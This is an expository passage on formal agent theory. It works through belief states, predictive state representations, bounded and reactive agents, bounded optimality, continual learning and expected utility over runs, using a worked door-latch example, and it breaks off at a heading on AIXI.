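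Tracking only the most probable state is not always enough. If the door started fresh with probability 0.7 and strained with probability 0.3, an agent that treated it as fresh might push at once and would then jam it three times in ten. The push also shows why Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the environment from those that gather information. It can open the door, and if it fails, the agent learns exactly what condition the latch is in.

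An agent cannot always be certain which state it is in. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is somewhere in a row of four squares. It can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move past either end leaves the agent where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now probably at the eastern end, but because any move can fail, it cannot rule out the other two squares until it sees the goal.

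Once an agent has its belief state, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its estimate of the current hidden state or its expected reward. Belief states are therefore Markov, like the groups of histories in the door example, but there may be infinitely many belief states. With the uncertain start above, the door example needs only six: the two mixed ones in the table, and the four in which the agent is certain that the door is strained, rested, open or jammed. In the float and reset example, however, each additional float produces a new distribution over the five positions.

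### Predictions in place of hidden states

To calculate a belief state, the agent needs to know the hidden states and how they change, which Majeed calls a strong assumption. Littman and colleagues propose predictive state representations, which describe the situation using only the probabilities of future observations.

The basic unit of a predictive state representation is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as wait·C·push·O. The prediction for a test is the probability that these observations would occur in this order if the agent performed these actions. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if their predictions always determine the predictions for every other test.

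For a closed door, the three tests push·O, push·C and push·J are enough. Their predictions are the probabilities that an immediate push would open the door, leave it closed or jam it.

| Condition of the door | push·O | push·C | push·J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Strained | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rested | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh or strained, ½ each | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

We write the three predictions as o, c and j. Waiting changes them from (o, c, j) to (o + j, c, 0), because a door that would have jammed will now open. For the uncertain start, waiting changes (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2, 0), which agrees with the belief calculation. If the agent pushes and the door stays closed, the predictions become (0, 0, 1). Neither rule refers to a fresh, strained or rested latch. Someone with many identical doors could estimate all the numbers by pushing and waiting, without a theory of how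 the latch works.

Littman and colleagues prove that a system with a finite POMDP model never needs more tests than the smallest such model has hidden states. The proof starts by listing, for each test, its probability of success from each hidden state. In the order fresh, strained, rested, the door's lists are:

- push·O: (0.6, 0, 1)
- push·C: (0.4, 0, 0)
- push·J: (0, 1, 0)
- wait·C·push·O: (0.6, 1, 1)

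The last list is the sum of the lists for push·O and push·J, so its prediction is o + j whatever the agent believes about the latch. In general, if there are n hidden states, each list has n entries, and a set of lists in which none is a weighted sum of the others has at most n members. Every list outside the largest such set is a weighted sum of the lists in it, and its prediction is the same weighted sum of their predictions. Littman and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds suitable tests by extending shorter ones one step at a time.

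For the float and reset system, the algorithm finds five tests, the same as the number of positions. Littman and colleagues show that two would be enough if the update were not limited to weighted sums. The first is whether a reset now would show 1, and the second is whether a reset after one more float would. The predicted probabilities are 1 and 0.5 straight after a reset, 0.5 and 0.5 after one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 after two. Each pair occurs after only one number of floats since the last reset, so it determines all other predictions.

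These results show that predictions can replace hidden states without requiring a larger representation. Littman and colleagues suggested that an agent might also learn the predictions more easily, which was the main attraction of the idea, but they left that question to later work. They also left out rewards, which could matter if, for example, strain damaged a door's hinge and the agent never observed the damage. Two doors might then have the same predictions for every test but different consequences for the owner.

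### Whether a state is a fact or a summary

Majeed defines a state as a label for some features of the history, which is useful if it helps predict something that matters. A self-driving car might record the speed, acceleration and colour of another car, but it does not need the colour to predict whether the other car will stop. He describes a POMDP as a soft grouping of histories because it assigns each history a probability distribution over states instead of a single state.

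Lu and colleagues define the environment by the probability of each observation given the history and the latest action. They leave out hidden states because the agent interacts with the environment only through actions and observations. The agent keeps a "situational state", a summary of limited size whose form the designer chooses. In their example of an agent that plays arcade games, the summary consists of the most recent screen images. They acknowledge that such a summary can make the agent perform worse than it could with unlimited memory and computation.

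However, once the actions, the observations and τ are fixed, the modeller cannot choose whether two histories have the same futures. A modeller who merges the strained and rested states can no longer predict whether the next push will jam the door or open it. Splitting the fresh state into loose and stiff does not change the probability of any run, so no experiment of pushing and waiting could show which version is right.

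A locksmith could open up the lock to see whether the latch is loose or stiff before anyone pushes it, but the agent has no action that does this. If the modeller adds an action "inspect", the two versions can give different predictions. Suppose that latches that look loose on inspection always open at the first push, and those that look stiff never do. A single fresh state with a 0.6 chance of opening would then be wrong, and the modeller would have to distinguish loose latches from stiff ones.

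## How the agent chooses: perception, memory and programs

An agent function assigns an action to every history but does not specify how to build an agent that behaves this way. Wooldridge therefore breaks the function into three parts. One observes the environment, another updates the agent's memory, and the third chooses the action.

### Perception, memory and action

X again stands for the full states of the environment, including anything hidden from the agent, and E for the observations. I is the set of the agent's internal states. Wooldridge's three functions are then

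see : X → E

next : I × E → I

action : I → A

The agent starts in some internal state i₀ and repeats the following cycle:

1. The environment is in state x, and the agent receives the observation see(x).
2. The agent's internal state changes from i to next(i, see(x)).
3. The agent performs the action that belongs to its new internal state.

The environment then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. On a mobile robot, the function *see* could be a video camera. For a software agent, it could be a system command that returns information about the computer.

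An agent for the door can work with two internal states, or modes, called "push" and "wait". It pushes in push mode and waits in wait mode, and it switches modes every time it sees a closed door. Because the agent updates its mode before it acts, it has to start in wait mode for its first action to be a push.

| Cycle | Door | Observation | Old mode | New mode | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
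| 1 | Fresh | C | wait | push | push |
| 2 | Strained, if the push failed | C | push | wait | wait |
| 3 | Rested | C | wait | push | push |

The push in the third cycle is certain to open the door. This two-mode agent has the same runs as the patient agent, but it remembers only its current mode.

### What the agent can tell apart

Wooldridge uses his thermostat to show that different states can look the same to an agent. He describes its environment by whether the room temperature is OK and whether John Major is Prime Minister, which gives four states. The thermostat senses only the temperature, so each of its two observations covers two states, one in which Major is Prime Minister and one in which he is not.

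Two states x and x′ are indistinguishable to an agent if see(x) = see(x′). This relation divides X into groups. Formal definitions of what an agent knows also start from these groups. The agent's perception is perfect if there are as many groups as states, and the agent perceives nothing if there is only one group. The door has five hidden states but only three groups, because fresh, strained and rested all look like C.

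Merging states handicaps an agent only if those states call for different actions, so Wooldridge's claim that perception is less effective the coarser the groups are does not always hold. The thermostat loses nothing by ignoring the Prime Minister, who has no effect on the room. The door agent does lose something, because a push that is safe when the door is rested jams it when it is strained. Memory can sometimes make up for this loss, as the two modes do here.

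The function see, which belongs to the agent in Wooldridge's model, does the same job as Russell and Subramanian's perceptual filter, which belongs to the environment. This difference doesn't affect the runs of a given agent in a given environment, but it matters when the designer changes one of them. Replacing a robot's camera creates a new agent in Wooldridge's model, but in Russell and Subramanian's it puts the same agent function in a new environment.

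Their arrangement makes it easier to test one agent in many environments, since the agent function needs only the right kind of observations as input. Wooldridge's function *see* has to assign an observation to every state of a particular environment, so the designer must extend it before moving the agent to another. But his version suits a designer who has not decided which sensor to buy.

### From internal states to agent functions and back

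Two agents can be behaviourally equivalent in one environment, meaning that they have the same runs there, but not in another. Suppose a timer agent pushes on odd-numbered steps and waits on even-numbered ones, whatever it sees, while the patient agent waits whenever the door is open. At the usual door, the two have the same runs because every run ends when the door opens. If the door kept responding after it opened, the timer agent would push the open door on step 3, while the patient agent would wait.

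Every agent with internal states has a behaviourally equivalent agent function. Wooldridge states this without a proof, but the proof is short. Let i(h) be the internal state in which the agent chooses its action after history h. Then

i(x₀) = next(i₀, see(x₀))

i(h·a·x) = next(i(h), see(x))

These two lines give i(h) for every state-ending history, one step at a time. Now define Ag(h) as the action that belongs to i(h). Both agents perform the same first action in any environment. If they have acted alike throughout a history h, the agent with internal states is now in i(h), so both perform the same action again. The environment therefore has the same possible responses to each of them, and their runs are the same. (If the updates were random, one history could lead to several internal states, and Ag(h) would be a probability distribution over actions.)

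Conversely, an agent with unlimited memory can implement any agent function that depends only on what the agent has observed and done. Let I be the set of all records of these observations and actions, let next add the latest entry to the record, and let action apply the agent function to it. A deterministic agent can leave its own actions out of the record because it can work them out from its observations.

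The converse fails when memory is fixed and finite. One possible behavior is to wait once after the first failed push, twice after the second, three times after the third, and so on. An agent with m internal states that behaved this way in front of a locked door would eventually have to wait more than m times in a row. It sees C every time, so its next internal state depends only on its current one. Among m + 1 consecutive waits, at least two must occur in the same internal state. The agent then repeats the same cycle of waits forever and never pushes again.

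In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for learning agents. Any agent can summarise its history, but a real one has to calculate each new summary from its previous summary, latest action and latest observation. This restriction rules out some summaries. The agent with growing patience needs only to know "push now" or "wait now" to choose its next action, but it can't keep that information up to date with any finite summary.

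Under one definition, a bounded agent has a finite set of internal states, chooses its actions based on its current state, and updates that state by a deterministic rule. An internal state includes everything about the agent, such as its memory, parameters and rules for changing them. By this definition, every learning program written so far that has no access to random bits is a bounded agent. The definition allows random actions but not random updates, an acknowledged limit on its generality.

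### Agents that use only part of the history

Instead of limiting the number of internal states, a designer can limit which parts of the history affect the choice. Laurence and colleagues define three such limits:

- An agent is reactive if it performs the same action after any two histories that end in the same state.
- It is k-reactive if it performs the same action after any two histories that share their last k states and the k − 1 actions between them.
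- It is oblivious if it performs the same action after any two histories of the same length.

Wooldridge's thermostat, the persistent agent and the idle agent at the door are all reactive. The patient agent is 2-reactive, because it waits if its last action was a push and pushes otherwise. The timer agent is oblivious. An oblivious agent has a clock, which a k-reactive agent lacks, although Laurence and colleagues suggest thinking of oblivious agents as "0-reactive".

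No deterministic reactive agent is sure to open the door. Such an agent has one fixed action for C, so it has the same runs as either the persistent agent, which may jam the door, or the idle agent, which never opens it. Its actions for O and J don't matter, because the run has ended by then. The two-mode agent is sure to open the door, so one bit of memory is enough.

The same two modes also work when somebody may have tried the door just before the agent arrived. The agent only has to start in push mode, so that it waits first. If its first push fails, it waits again and its second push succeeds. The agent never has to estimate the condition of the latch.

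An agent can therefore need less memory to succeed than to predict what will happen. No fixed number of recent states and actions is enough to predict this door, yet a 2-reactive agent is sure to open it. The difference is greater for the latch that can build up strain without limit. No finite set of Markov states describes that latch, but an agent with three internal states can open the door, however much strain has built up, by repeating "wait, wait, push". Each failed round removes two units of strain and adds one, until two waits remove all the strain and the next push works.

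Every k-reactive agent needs only a finite memory, because it can drop the oldest item from its record whenever it adds a new one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this construction for players in repeated games who respond only to recent moves. However, some agents with finite memory are not k-reactive for any k. Suppose a light shows red or green on the first step only, and the agent must act on the colour much later. One bit is enough to remember the colour, but for any k, the light will eventually be too far back for a k-reactive agent to use.

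A clock can take the place of memory. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) compares controllers with a limited number of internal states, or nodes. A one-node controller with a clock can perform different actions at different steps, such as push, wait, push. Without a clock, a deterministic one-node controller can only repeat one action, so it needs a second node to open the door.

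Nixon's main result is that a model can merge two histories if every controller in a given class would get the same observations after either one. For a fixed class, this merging produces exactly one smallest model. At the latch with growing strain, capped at ten units to keep it finite, "always push" and "always wait" both fail whether the strain is one unit or two, so a deterministic one-node controller without a clock cannot distinguish these cases. A two-node controller that waits and then pushes can, because it opens the door at one unit of strain but not at two. Nixon's exact guarantees cover goals that depend on observations and actions. If the reward depends on something hidden, Nixon gives only an approximate bound, which can be too loose to be useful.

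### Counting the choices

The main advantage of these restrictions is size. Starting from a closed door, there are 43 histories of up to two actions that end in a state, and an agent can assign either of two actions to each.

| Kind of agent | Binary choices to specify | Number of possible agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 3 | 2³ = 8 |
| Two-mode | 9 (six for next, two for action, one for the starting mode) | 2⁹ = 512 |
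| 2-reactive | 19 | 2¹⁹ = 524,288 |
| Full table for histories of up to two actions | 43 | 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion |

Allowing for one more action would increase the full table from 43 entries to 259 but leave the other three rows unchanged. In Laurence and colleagues' terms, a reactive agent needs about |E| log₂|A| bits, where |E| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The size of a k-reactive agent grows roughly as (|E| × |A|)ᵏ, so these agents are practical only for small k. An oblivious agent that stops after m actions needs m log₂|A| bits, however many states there are.

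Most of the 8.8 trillion tables differ only at histories that cannot occur at this door. Only six of the 43 histories are possible and leave the door closed, so only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of choices matter. Eight of these combinations guarantee that the door opens within three actions. In all eight, the agent pushes, waits if the push fails, and then pushes again. They differ only in the action chosen after histories that begin with a wait or contain two pushes in a row.

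Laurence and colleagues point out that a designer who considers only reactive agents may miss agents that would succeed. Deciding whether a successful reactive agent exists can also be hard, even though each candidate is small.

### Agent functions and agent programs

Even a small table does not tell us whether a given machine can act on it in time. Russell and Subramanian separate the agent function, which is purely a description of behaviour, from the agent program that produces the behaviour. A program runs on an architecture M, which they define as

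M : L_M × I × E → I × A

L_M is the finite set of programs that the machine can run. At each time step, the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest observation, runs a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision, the action may be null, which at the door means "wait".

Agent(l, M) is the agent function that program l implements on machine M, and it depends on both. Suppose a program's only rule is to push whenever the door is closed. On a machine that decides within one step, it behaves like the persistent agent and may jam the door. On a machine that needs two steps for each decision, it produces wait, push, wait, push, and is sure to open the door. The delay helps here, but usually it does not. An action may also be a response to something the agent observed many steps earlier.

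The feasible functions of a machine are those that at least one of its programs implements:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Some agent functions must be missing from this set, because L_M is finite and there are infinitely many agent functions. Time is the other limitation. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but feasible only if the output arrives at the right step. In chess, a program could search every line of play to the end to find the best move. Russell and Subramanian estimate that such a program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so on a real computer it implements an agent function that loses on time.

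This is their objection to perfect rationality as a standard for designers. Let V(f) measure how well an agent function does, on average, in the environments that matter. The perfectly rational agent and the bounded-optimal agent are then

f_opt = the agent function f that gives the highest V(f)

l_opt = the program l in L_M that gives the highest V(Agent(l, M))

Often no program on the machine implements f_opt, the best agent function, but l_opt always exists because it is defined as the best program the machine can run. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, so it can hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which.

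The agent could also choose the best computation for each decision, but that choice takes time too and can be harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer compares whole programs in advance.

A numerical example shows how the best program depends on timing. An agent has three procedures for making a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the expected rewards of their answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline, the agent should run the best procedure that can finish in time, which is the second if the deadline is 6 seconds and the third if it is 8. Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and that the agent then uses the best answer it has. Running all three in order gives

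0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

because the first answer is the best available between seconds 2 and 7, the second is the best after that, and the third procedure never finishes. Running only the second also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while running only the third gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The procedure with the best answers is no longer the best choice.

Limits on memory can also change which behaviour is rational. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's result on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players without such limits know how many rounds there will be, the only equilibrium is to defect. If the players are finite automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

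*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes two main formal approaches to bounded rationality. One adds a penalty for resource use to the agent's objective. The other, which includes bounded optimality, looks for the best agent within a restricted class. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts the agent's own work, including reading observations, deciding which computations to run and updating beliefs. It contrasts this with AIXI, whose ideal policy takes no account of the agent's computation. The agent it describes can keep programs and unfinished computations in memory, so work done now may save work on later decisions.

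### Learning as a property of agent functions

An agent function already covers learning, because learning means responding differently to the same observation after different experiences. It is less obvious what it means for an agent to finish learning. Abel and colleagues propose two measures for bounded agents. The first is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce the agent's behaviour from a given time onwards. An agent has converged in behaviour when this number stops falling. The second is the largest difference in expected future performance between two visits to the same internal state. An agent has converged in performance when this difference stops falling.

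Their agents never stop acting, so we assume that an open door stays open, a jammed door stays jammed, and the two-mode agent stays in wait mode once it sees an open door. A first push succeeds with probability 0.6. Performance is the long-run fraction of time that the door is open.

| Agent | Smallest number of internal states | Largest difference in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-mode | 2 at first, 1 after the third action | 0 throughout |
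| Persistent | 1 throughout | 0.6 at first, 0 after the first push |

The persistent agent's behaviour has converged from the start because its internal state never changes. Its performance has not converged, since its prospects fall from 0.6 to 0 if its first push fails. The two-mode agent's performance has converged from the start, but its behaviour has not. Abel and colleagues prove that, in general, either behaviour or performance can converge first.

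By the first measure, every bounded agent converges in behaviour. The number of internal states is a whole number that never rises and cannot fall below 1, so it must eventually stop falling. A converged agent can still keep changing its action. In front of a locked door, the timer agent switches between pushing and waiting for ever, but it has converged from the start because it always needs two internal states.

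*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines agents that never stop learning by comparing an agent with a chosen set of simpler agents, called a basis. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each history, and the agent does what that member would do. In a neural network, for example, each setting of the weights could be one member, and the learning rule could be the training method that adjusts them. The agent reaches the basis if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like one member for ever. It is a continual learning agent if a learning rule over the basis can produce its behaviour but it never reaches the basis. A problem is a continual reinforcement learning problem if all the best agents are continual learning agents.

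They illustrate this with an environment that has ten sets of rules, each with a different best policy. At each step, it has a 0.001 probability of switching at random between them, and the agent cannot see which set is in force. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. One version always gave new experience the same weight, while the other gradually reduced the weight to zero. The version that kept learning earned more reward, averaged over 250 runs.

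The definition depends heavily on the basis. If the basis consists of "always push" and "always wait", the timer agent at the locked door is a continual learning agent because it never settles on either. Yet few people would say that it learns anything, and by the earlier definition it has already converged. If we add the timer agent to the basis, it is no longer a continual learner. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary point of reference. They say that memory, computing power and the choice of network restrict the options in practice. Engineers therefore have a reasonable basis to work with, but the agent function alone does not determine whether an agent is learning. Even with the basis fixed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent reaches it.

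Later work has kept the framework but disagreed about how to use it. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) note that continual reinforcement learning still has no agreed definition. They divide the agent into a fixed way of grouping histories, a set of policies over the groups, and a learning rule that selects a policy. They judge the agent by "hindsight rationality". At each point in the agent's history, they compare its expected reward over a set period with what it would expect after a given change of policy. The average shortfall should approach zero.

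Bowling and Elelimy concede that this does not rank agents clearly, because different agents end up in different situations. For example, once the persistent agent has jammed the door, no policy does better than any other, so the agent's average shortfall approaches zero even though it caused the jam. The agent would still fail their standard, which requires a small shortfall in every environment.

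*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's limits. Its agent has an internal state, an update function and an output function, much like Wooldridge's, but it is itself a computation inside an environment that is always larger than it is. The agent's objective is to keep producing behaviour that is increasingly complex but still predictable from its past experience, and an agent that stops learning does worse by this measure. In the paper's experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this behaviour, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. The need to keep learning depends on this objective, since an agent that only has to open one door can stop once the door is open.

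*Position* (2026), subtitled "Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual", uses the same division into policies and a learning rule to argue against the usual practice of training a policy and then keeping it fixed after deployment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) considers agents built on large language models, which can learn by changing the model's parameters, the memories and skills stored in the surrounding software, or both. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the parameters, memories and skills all belong to the agent's internal state, so an agent with a fixed model can still learn by updating its stored memories.

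*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds practical conditions on resources and testing to the 2023 definition, and lists ten properties that a continual learner should ideally have. It states that no known published evaluation shows a single agent with all ten, and that even such an agent would not necessarily be a continual learner.

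## Probabilities and utilities over runs

When τ returns only sets of states, we can tell that the patient agent always opens the door and that the persistent agent may jam it, but not how likely a jam is or whether avoiding it is worth an extra step. To answer such questions, we need to give each run a probability and a number for how good it is.

### The probability of a history

From here on, τ returns a distribution over next states, and the agent may also randomise. τ(e | h·a) is the probability that state e follows the history h·a, and Ag(a | h) is the probability that the agent chooses action a after h. The first push at the door opens it with probability 0.6, so τ(O | C·push) = 0.6 and τ(C | C·push) = 0.4. Every other possible transition of the door has probability 1.

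The probability of a history starts at 1, because the initial state is given, and grows one factor at a time:

P(h·a) = P(h) × Ag(a | h)

P(h·a·e) = P(h·a) × τ(e | h·a)

The agent supplies a factor at every state-ending history, and the environment supplies one at every action-ending history. If we collect the agent's factors in one product and the environment's in another, we get

P(h) = P_Ag(h) × P_τ(h)

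Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin whenever the door is closed, pushing on heads and waiting on tails. In the history C·push·C·wait·C·push·O, each of the agent's three actions has probability ½, and the door's responses have probabilities 0.4, 1 and 1. The history therefore has probability (½)³ × 0.4 = 0.05. The patient agent takes the same three actions with certainty, so its probability of producing this history is 0.4.

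P_τ(h) is the probability that the environment would produce the states in h if the actions in h had been decided in advance. It can differ from the conditional probability of the states given the actions, because an agent's actions can reveal which states it saw. For example, the patient agent waits only after a failure, so if we learn that it pushed, waited and pushed, we can be certain that its first push failed. Given those actions, the door's states C, C, O have probability 1, whereas P_τ(h) is 0.4. Majeed marks the distinction with a double bar, writing μ(e ‖ h·a) where the history and action are inputs to a function and keeping the single bar for ordinary conditional probabilities.

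### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Suppose that there are two kinds of door, which look the same. A first push opens an easy door with probability 0.6 and a hard door with probability 0.2. The agent thinks that the two are equally likely, so each has weight w = ½. By Bayes' rule, after a history h the new weight of the easy door is

w₁ P_Ag(h) P₁(h) / (w₁ P_Ag(h) P₁(h) + w₂ P_Ag(h) P₂(h))

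where P₁ and P₂ are the environment's products for the easy and the hard door. The agent's product P_Ag(h) appears in every term, so it cancels. Only the doors' factors are left. After a failed first push they give

easy: ½ × 0.4 = 0.2

hard: ½ × 0.8 = 0.4

so the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The result is the same for an agent that always begins with a push and for one that does so once in a hundred times. Having pushed tells the agent nothing about the door. It only determines which of the door's probabilities apply.

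The cancellation depends on the agent knowing what it did. If the coin-tossing agent has seen C, C but has no record of its action, it must average over both possibilities. An easy door would still be closed with probability ½ × 0.4 + ½ = 0.7, and a hard one with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ = 0.9. The weights become 0.44 and 0.56, and a coin with a different bias would give different weights.

It also depends on the agent's choices being the same function of the history whichever door is there. If a passer-by watches a caretaker who knows the doors and pushes only the easy ones, the caretaker's factors differ between the two hypotheses and do not cancel. The passer-by can then conclude from the push alone that the door is easy.

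### From finite histories to infinite runs

Leuştean assigns a probability to each run of an agent and states that these probabilities add up to 1. This is true of the patient agent but not of the idle agent, because the slides count only finite runs and the idle agent has none.

Adding infinite runs to the list is not enough. Suppose the coin-tossing agent stands at a locked door that no push can open or jam. Any particular sequence of n actions has probability (½)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so every infinite run has probability zero, and a sum over single runs would also be zero.

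Majeed therefore assigns probabilities to sets of infinite runs. The cylinder of a history h is the set of all infinite runs that begin with h, and its probability is P(h). These probabilities are consistent. When the agent moves after h, the cylinder of h divides into the cylinders of h·push and h·wait, whose probabilities add up to P(h) because the agent's two factors add up to 1. The same holds when the environment moves. Carathéodory's extension theorem then guarantees that exactly one probability measure on infinite runs gives every cylinder its assigned probability.

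The measure assigns probabilities to events that cannot always be decided from a finite history. If an open door stays open, the event "the door eventually opens" is the union of countably many cylinders, one for each history that ends when the door opens. For the coin-tossing agent at the usual door, the probabilities of these cylinders add up to 0.8.

"Certain" can mean that an event happens in every possible run or that it has probability 1. The coin-tossing agent might get tails every time and wait for ever, so a run with no push is possible. That run has probability zero, so the agent pushes at some point with probability 1.

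### Utility on states and utility on runs

A utility is a number that represents how good something is. The simplest approach is to give one to each state. Leuştean lists four ways of turning these into a utility for the whole run: the lowest value, the highest, the sum and the average. With 1 for an open door, 0 for a closed one and −1 for a jammed one, they give:

| Run | Lowest | Highest | Sum | Average |
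|---|---|---|---|---|
| C·push·O | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C·push·C·wait·C·push·O | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C·push·C·push·J | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Waiting for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring a run by the lowest value among its states makes opening the door no better than leaving it closed, and scoring it by the highest makes jamming the door no worse than leaving it closed. The sum does not depend on how long the agent took, while the average does but doesn't let the designer choose how much a delay counts.

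The alternative is a utility function on runs, u(r), which can depend on anything that happened. The standard example is Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette proposed in 1990 for testing agents. The agent moves up, down, left or right and pushes tiles into holes, which appear at random and disappear again after a while. Its utility is

u(r) = number of holes filled in r / number of holes that appeared in r

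The share of holes that the agent fills during a run is 1 if it fills every hole and 0 if it fills none. A run in which no hole appears needs a separate rule. The grid at one moment does not determine the share, because it does not show how many holes the agent missed earlier. Experimenters run the simulation for a fixed number of steps, repeat it several times and average the results. An agent that changes its plans tends to score higher. If the agent is pushing a tile towards a hole three steps away and another opens one step to its right, the nearer hole is more likely to be there when the tile arrives.

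Leuştean's slides concede that utilities can be hard to define and that people do not naturally think in such terms.

### Expected utility and the optimal agent

The expected utility of an agent is the average utility of its runs, weighted by their probabilities, and an optimal agent is one whose expected utility is at least as high as any other's:

EU(Ag) = the sum over all runs r of u(r) × P(r)

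Ag_opt = an agent Ag with the highest EU(Ag)

For the door, let a run be worth 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for every action.

| Agent | Run | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | C·push·O | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Patient | C·push·C·wait·C·push·O | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Persistent | C·push·O | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Persistent | C·push·C·push·J | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The patient agent scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the persistent agent scores 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46. The idle agent's penalties grow without limit, so it ranks below any agent with a finite score.

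To find out whether any agent does better than 0.82, we can work backwards. Researchers in reinforcement learning use two value functions, which correspond to the two kinds of history. V(h) is the best expected utility still to come after a state-ending history, and Q(h·a) is the same after an action-ending one, counting the cost of a. Q averages over the environment's responses, while V takes the best action:

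Q(C·push·C·push) = −0.1

Q(C·push·C·wait) = −0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8, so V(C·push·C) = 0.8

Q(C·push) = −0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82

Waiting first would leave the door unchanged and reduce utility by 0.1, so Q(C·wait) = 0.72. The patient agent makes the better choice each time, so it is optimal.

Leuştean points out that an optimal agent does best on average, but not necessarily every time. Suppose again that somebody may have just tried the door, so it starts fresh or strained with probability ½ each. An agent that waits first and is patient afterwards scores 0.76, while one that pushes first and is patient afterwards scores 0.36. Yet three times in ten, pushing immediately would have opened the door one step sooner.

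The best choice also depends on the penalty for each action, in ways a designer may not intend. With a penalty of c per action, waiting and pushing again after a failed push is worth 1 − 2c, and jamming the door is worth −c. If c is greater than 1, the agent should jam the door deliberately, because that ends the run and avoids further penalties.

### What randomising can do for an agent without memory

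The persistent agent's score of 0.46 is the best a deterministic reactive agent can achieve, but a reactive agent can also randomise. Suppose it pushes with probability q whenever the door is closed.

1. Up to and including its first push, it takes 1/q actions on average.
2. With probability 0.4 this push fails. The next action is a push with probability q, which jams the door.
3. With probability 1 − q the next action is a wait instead. The agent then takes another 1/q actions on average until it pushes, and the door opens.

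The door opens with probability 0.6 + 0.4(1 − q) = 1 − 0.4q. The average number of actions is 1/q + 0.4(1 + (1 − q)/q), which simplifies to 1.4/q. So

EU = 1 − 0.4q − 0.14/q

Pushing less often makes a jam less likely but the run longer. The best value is q = √0.35, or about 0.59. The agent then opens the door 76 per cent of the time, takes about 2.4 actions and scores about 0.53. That is better than the persistent agent's score, but the gain is only a fifth of what memory would add.

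This may seem to conflict with a result of Alexander and colleagues, who consider measures that average an agent's performance over many environments. They prove that any agent at a strict local maximum of such a measure is, in a certain sense, deterministic. They conclude that agents gain nothing from genuine random number generators, because a mixture of agents scores the weighted average of its members' scores, which cannot exceed the best of them.

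Their agents, however, can use the whole history. An agent that tosses coins as it goes behaves like one that tossed them all in advance. Each possible list of results gives a deterministic agent, and one of these agents does "push, wait, push", which scores 0.82. A reactive agent lacks the memory or clock needed to follow that sequence every time, but randomising lets it do so some of the time.

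### Mixtures of environments

An agent that does not know its environment can combine the possibilities into one. Kim and Lee define the mixture environment ξ (xi) in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). In the notation used here,

P_ξ(h) = the sum over all candidate environments ν of w(ν) × P_ν(h)

where w(ν) is the weight that the agent gives to ν at the start. The mixture is an environment like any other, so an agent can be optimal in it.

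The mixture needs no separate learning rule. Suppose that the agent faces two doors in a row from the same manufacturer, so both are easy or both are hard. In the mixture, the first push on the first door succeeds with probability 0.4. The probability that it fails and that the first push on the second door succeeds is

½ × 0.4 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2

Dividing by 0.6, the probability of the failure, gives 1/3. The updated weights give the same answer, because 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3. So the mixture is history-dependent across the two doors, even though what happens at one door doesn't affect another door of either kind.

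An agent that is optimal in the mixture will also explore when the information is worth the cost. Suppose that at each door it can use a side entrance instead, for a certain utility of 0.782. The patient method is worth 0.7 + 0.2p at a door whose first push succeeds with probability p. With p = 0.4 this is 0.78, so at a single door the agent should take the side entrance. With two doors, it should try the first. If the first push succeeds, p rises to 0.5 and the second door is worth 0.8. If it fails, the agent takes the side entrance at the second. The plan is worth

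0.78 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.782 = 1.569

against 1.564 for using the side entrance twice. The agent needs no separate instinct for curiosity, because the value of what it might learn is already in the expected utility.

### AIXI

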